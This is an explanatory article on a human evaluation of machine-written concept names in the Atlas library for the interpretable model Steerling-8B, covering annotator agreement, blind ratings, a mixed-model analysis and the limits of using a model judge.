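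Lift favours rare words, as the uncorrected co-occurrence scores for topic models do. If "libration", a term for a moon's slight rocking, makes up 0.02% of the words in these chunks and 0.0001% of all words, its lift is 200. It would rank above "moon", which appears 25 times as often in the chunks. The study left out words that were too rare overall, but specialist terms can still make a list hard to read for people who don't know the field.

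Nine annotators wrote 303 names, usually three per concept, averaging 4.1 words each. They saw no machine-written name, description or source text. They also rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a single recognisable concept.

| Rating | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| 4 or 5 (recognisable) | 55% |
| 3 (borderline) | 27% |
| 1 or 2 (incoherent or noisy) | 17% |

The mean was 3.52. All these concepts came from clusters that had passed Mistral's coherence thresholds, yet people recognised a concept in only slightly more than half of their responses. The thresholds may still have worked, because Mistral rated tags, while people rated the words with the highest lift. A concept can have coherent tags and a confusing word list, for example if Atlas assigned it to the wrong chunks or if the words are obscure.

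Annotators agreed only moderately on these ratings. The intraclass correlation was 0.43 for single ratings, and the average of three ratings would have a reliability of about 0.69. All annotators agreed on whether the list was coherent for 53% of concepts, compared with about 26% expected by chance if three people each called 55% of lists coherent at random.

### Phase 2: rating names without knowing who wrote them

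In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the same word lists, again from 1 to 5. For each concept they usually saw five names:

- the Atlas name
- two names that other people had written in the first phase
- the name of a different concept from a nearby part of the subject classification
- the name of a different concept with a similar embedding

When a second human name was missing, a deliberately generic name took its place. The order was random, annotators didn't know where any name came from, and nobody rated a name they had written. This phase covered 34 concepts, and all eight annotators rated 20 of them. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 34 from the original 100.

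| Source of the name | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 | 1.04 | 205 |
| People | 3.50 | 1.17 | 402 |
| Concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 | 1.30 | 205 |
| Concept from a nearby subject | 2.08 | 1.11 | 205 |
| Generic name | 1.62 | 1.06 | 8 |

Annotators gave the wrong names low ratings, so they weren't simply approving anything plausible. Earlier surveys of whether people agreed with machine-written names couldn't rule that out. The Atlas names got a 4 or 5 in 79% of ratings, and the human names in 63%.

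The 1,025 ratings aren't independent, because the same people rated many names and some concepts are easier to name than others. Madsen and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed model, which estimates the effect of a name's source while allowing for these differences:

P(rating ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τₖ − η))

η = effect of the source + rater + concept + rating occasion + individual name

The values τₖ mark the boundaries between points on the scale, and a higher η makes high ratings more likely. The estimated odds of a higher rating are 2.38 times as large for an Atlas name as for a human one. For example, 63% of the human names' ratings were 4 or 5, so the odds were 63/37, or 1.70. Multiplying by 2.38 gives odds of 4.05, which correspond to about 80%, close to the 79% for Atlas names. The 95% credible interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.23 to 4.01, so the advantage could be slight or large.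 The estimated probability that Atlas names have any advantage is 0.99.

Atlas names also did better than human names in two simpler analyses. In direct comparisons on the same word list, the Atlas name beat a human name with a probability of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66). In a model that treats the ratings as ordinary numbers, the Atlas names' advantage was 0.47 points (interval 0.28 to 0.65).

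It is less clear what beating the human names proves. Mistral named each cluster from 50 to 100 tags, while people had only the word list. People in the first phase were therefore much like the research assistants who wrote "cursory" names for Ying and colleagues' topics from the top words alone. Experts who read the source texts might have written better names than either group. But the rating task should have favoured the human names, because raters judged them against the same words their writers had used.

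The ratings also test a name only against a word list, so they don't show whether it accurately describes the chunks. The mean of 2.72 for names with similar embeddings suggests that some neighbouring concepts were hard to tell apart using the word lists alone. Finding the boundaries between these concepts would require applying the names to texts.

### Clearer words, better names

Madsen and colleagues also examined whether the Atlas names did better when the word lists were more coherent. They argue that if Mistral were inventing plausible names regardless of the words listed, its advantage shouldn't depend much on how coherent the lists were.

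Ratings of a list's coherence in the first phase correlated at 0.46 with ratings of its Atlas name in the second, and at 0.42 with ratings of its human names. Atlas names were rated higher than human names by 0.22 points on the least coherent lists, 0.54 on the middle ones and 0.52 on the most coherent. This fits the argument, but the differences between these leads are uncertain because the three groups contained only 34 concepts in total. The correlations are also partly to be expected however Mistral chose its names, because no name can fit a jumble of words well. Atlas names were still slightly ahead on the least coherent lists, where a fluent name might appeal to raters without being right.

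In a simulation, the study had a greater than 0.99 chance of detecting a real difference (its statistical power) with about 20 fully rated concepts. This assumes the true advantage is as large as the one observed. If the true odds ratio were near 1.23, the power would be lower.

Power for the average comparison is also of little use for estimating how many bad names Atlas contains. Even if the 34 concepts had been a random sample and all 34 names had been good, up to about 8% of the library, or 2,800 names, could still plausibly be bad. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the study tests the naming method and doesn't certify each concept. They add that some concepts need expertise the annotators may have lacked, and that the ratings used word lists instead of full documents. They recommend further checks on particular subjects or concepts before people rely on them.

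### Agreement on groups and agreement on wording

The study shows that people often recognise a concept in the words and that they like the Atlas name for it, but it doesn't directly show that they arrive at the same name. The published agreement figures from the first phase are for coherence ratings, and Madsen and colleagues report no comparison of the 303 names with one another or with Atlas. Two annotators might both have given the same list a 5 for coherence, even if one named it "moons of the outer planets" and the other "tidal heating".

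*Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2019) measured whether people agree on which image regions they can name. Five people saw the regions that had contributed most to a bird-identification network's decisions for 12 species. Each person sorted the regions into groups, named the groups and could leave out any region that made no sense. For most species, they left out between 20% and 40% of the regions. They mostly agreed on which ones, since for most regions either all five gave a name or none did.

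Hamidi-Haines and colleagues then measured how closely two people's groups matched. In one published example, two people had both sorted 56 regions. Strict matching pairs each group with at most one of the other person's groups.

| First person's group | Second person's group | Regions in both |
|---|---|---|
| Wing | Open Wing | 23 |
| Eye | Eye | 12 |
| Beak | Nose | 7 |

The matched groups share 42 of the 56 regions, so agreement is 0.75. The average over all pairs of people and all species was 0.78, or 0.91 with a looser rule that lets one group match several. These figures aren't corrected for chance, and they measure agreement on the groups regardless of their names. "Beak" and "Nose" count as a match because they cover the same regions, although "Nose" is an odd word for part of a bird. "Open Wing" is narrower than "Wing", so two people applying these names to new pictures would get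 different results.

A direct test for Atlas would need to measure both kinds of agreement. People could judge whether pairs of independently written names mean the same thing, and others could apply each name to new chunks. ProxAnn comes closer to the second part, because its participants rated new texts against a category they had named, but each participant worked from their own name.

### The model judge and outside checks

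Guide Labs uses the human study to support another automatic measure, known concept alignment. For each of Steerling-8B's concepts, Mistral rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that the concept makes most likely match its name. Madsen and colleagues argue that a model judge is a reasonable substitute for people here, because people could recognise concepts in word lists and endorsed the Atlas names.

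That shows the question makes sense to people, but not that Mistral answers it as they would. The paper reports no Mistral ratings for the names that people rated in the second phase. Collecting them would have taken little work and would have shown whether the judge also prefers the right names to their neighbours. The judge's instructions also describe the concept names as "human-assigned", although Mistral wrote nearly all of them.

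The evidence also differs, because the lifted words come from texts that Atlas had labelled, while the tokens in the automatic measure come from what Steerling-8B learned. A name can fit the labelled texts and still describe the trained model's concept incompletely. For example, Madsen and colleagues describe a concept named "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender.

No one appears to have published an independent test of the Atlas names. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* doesn't say whether any annotators worked for Guide Labs. One outside study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), changed Steerling-8B's concept values to try to correct the model's errors. It describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, although medicine accounts for about 8% of the library.

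Guide Labs' *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* presents a second library, with 16,790 concepts from web text. In 2025 the company announced that it would release 10 billion tokens of web text with concept labels. Outside researchers could use such a release to have people apply each concept name to texts with and without that label.
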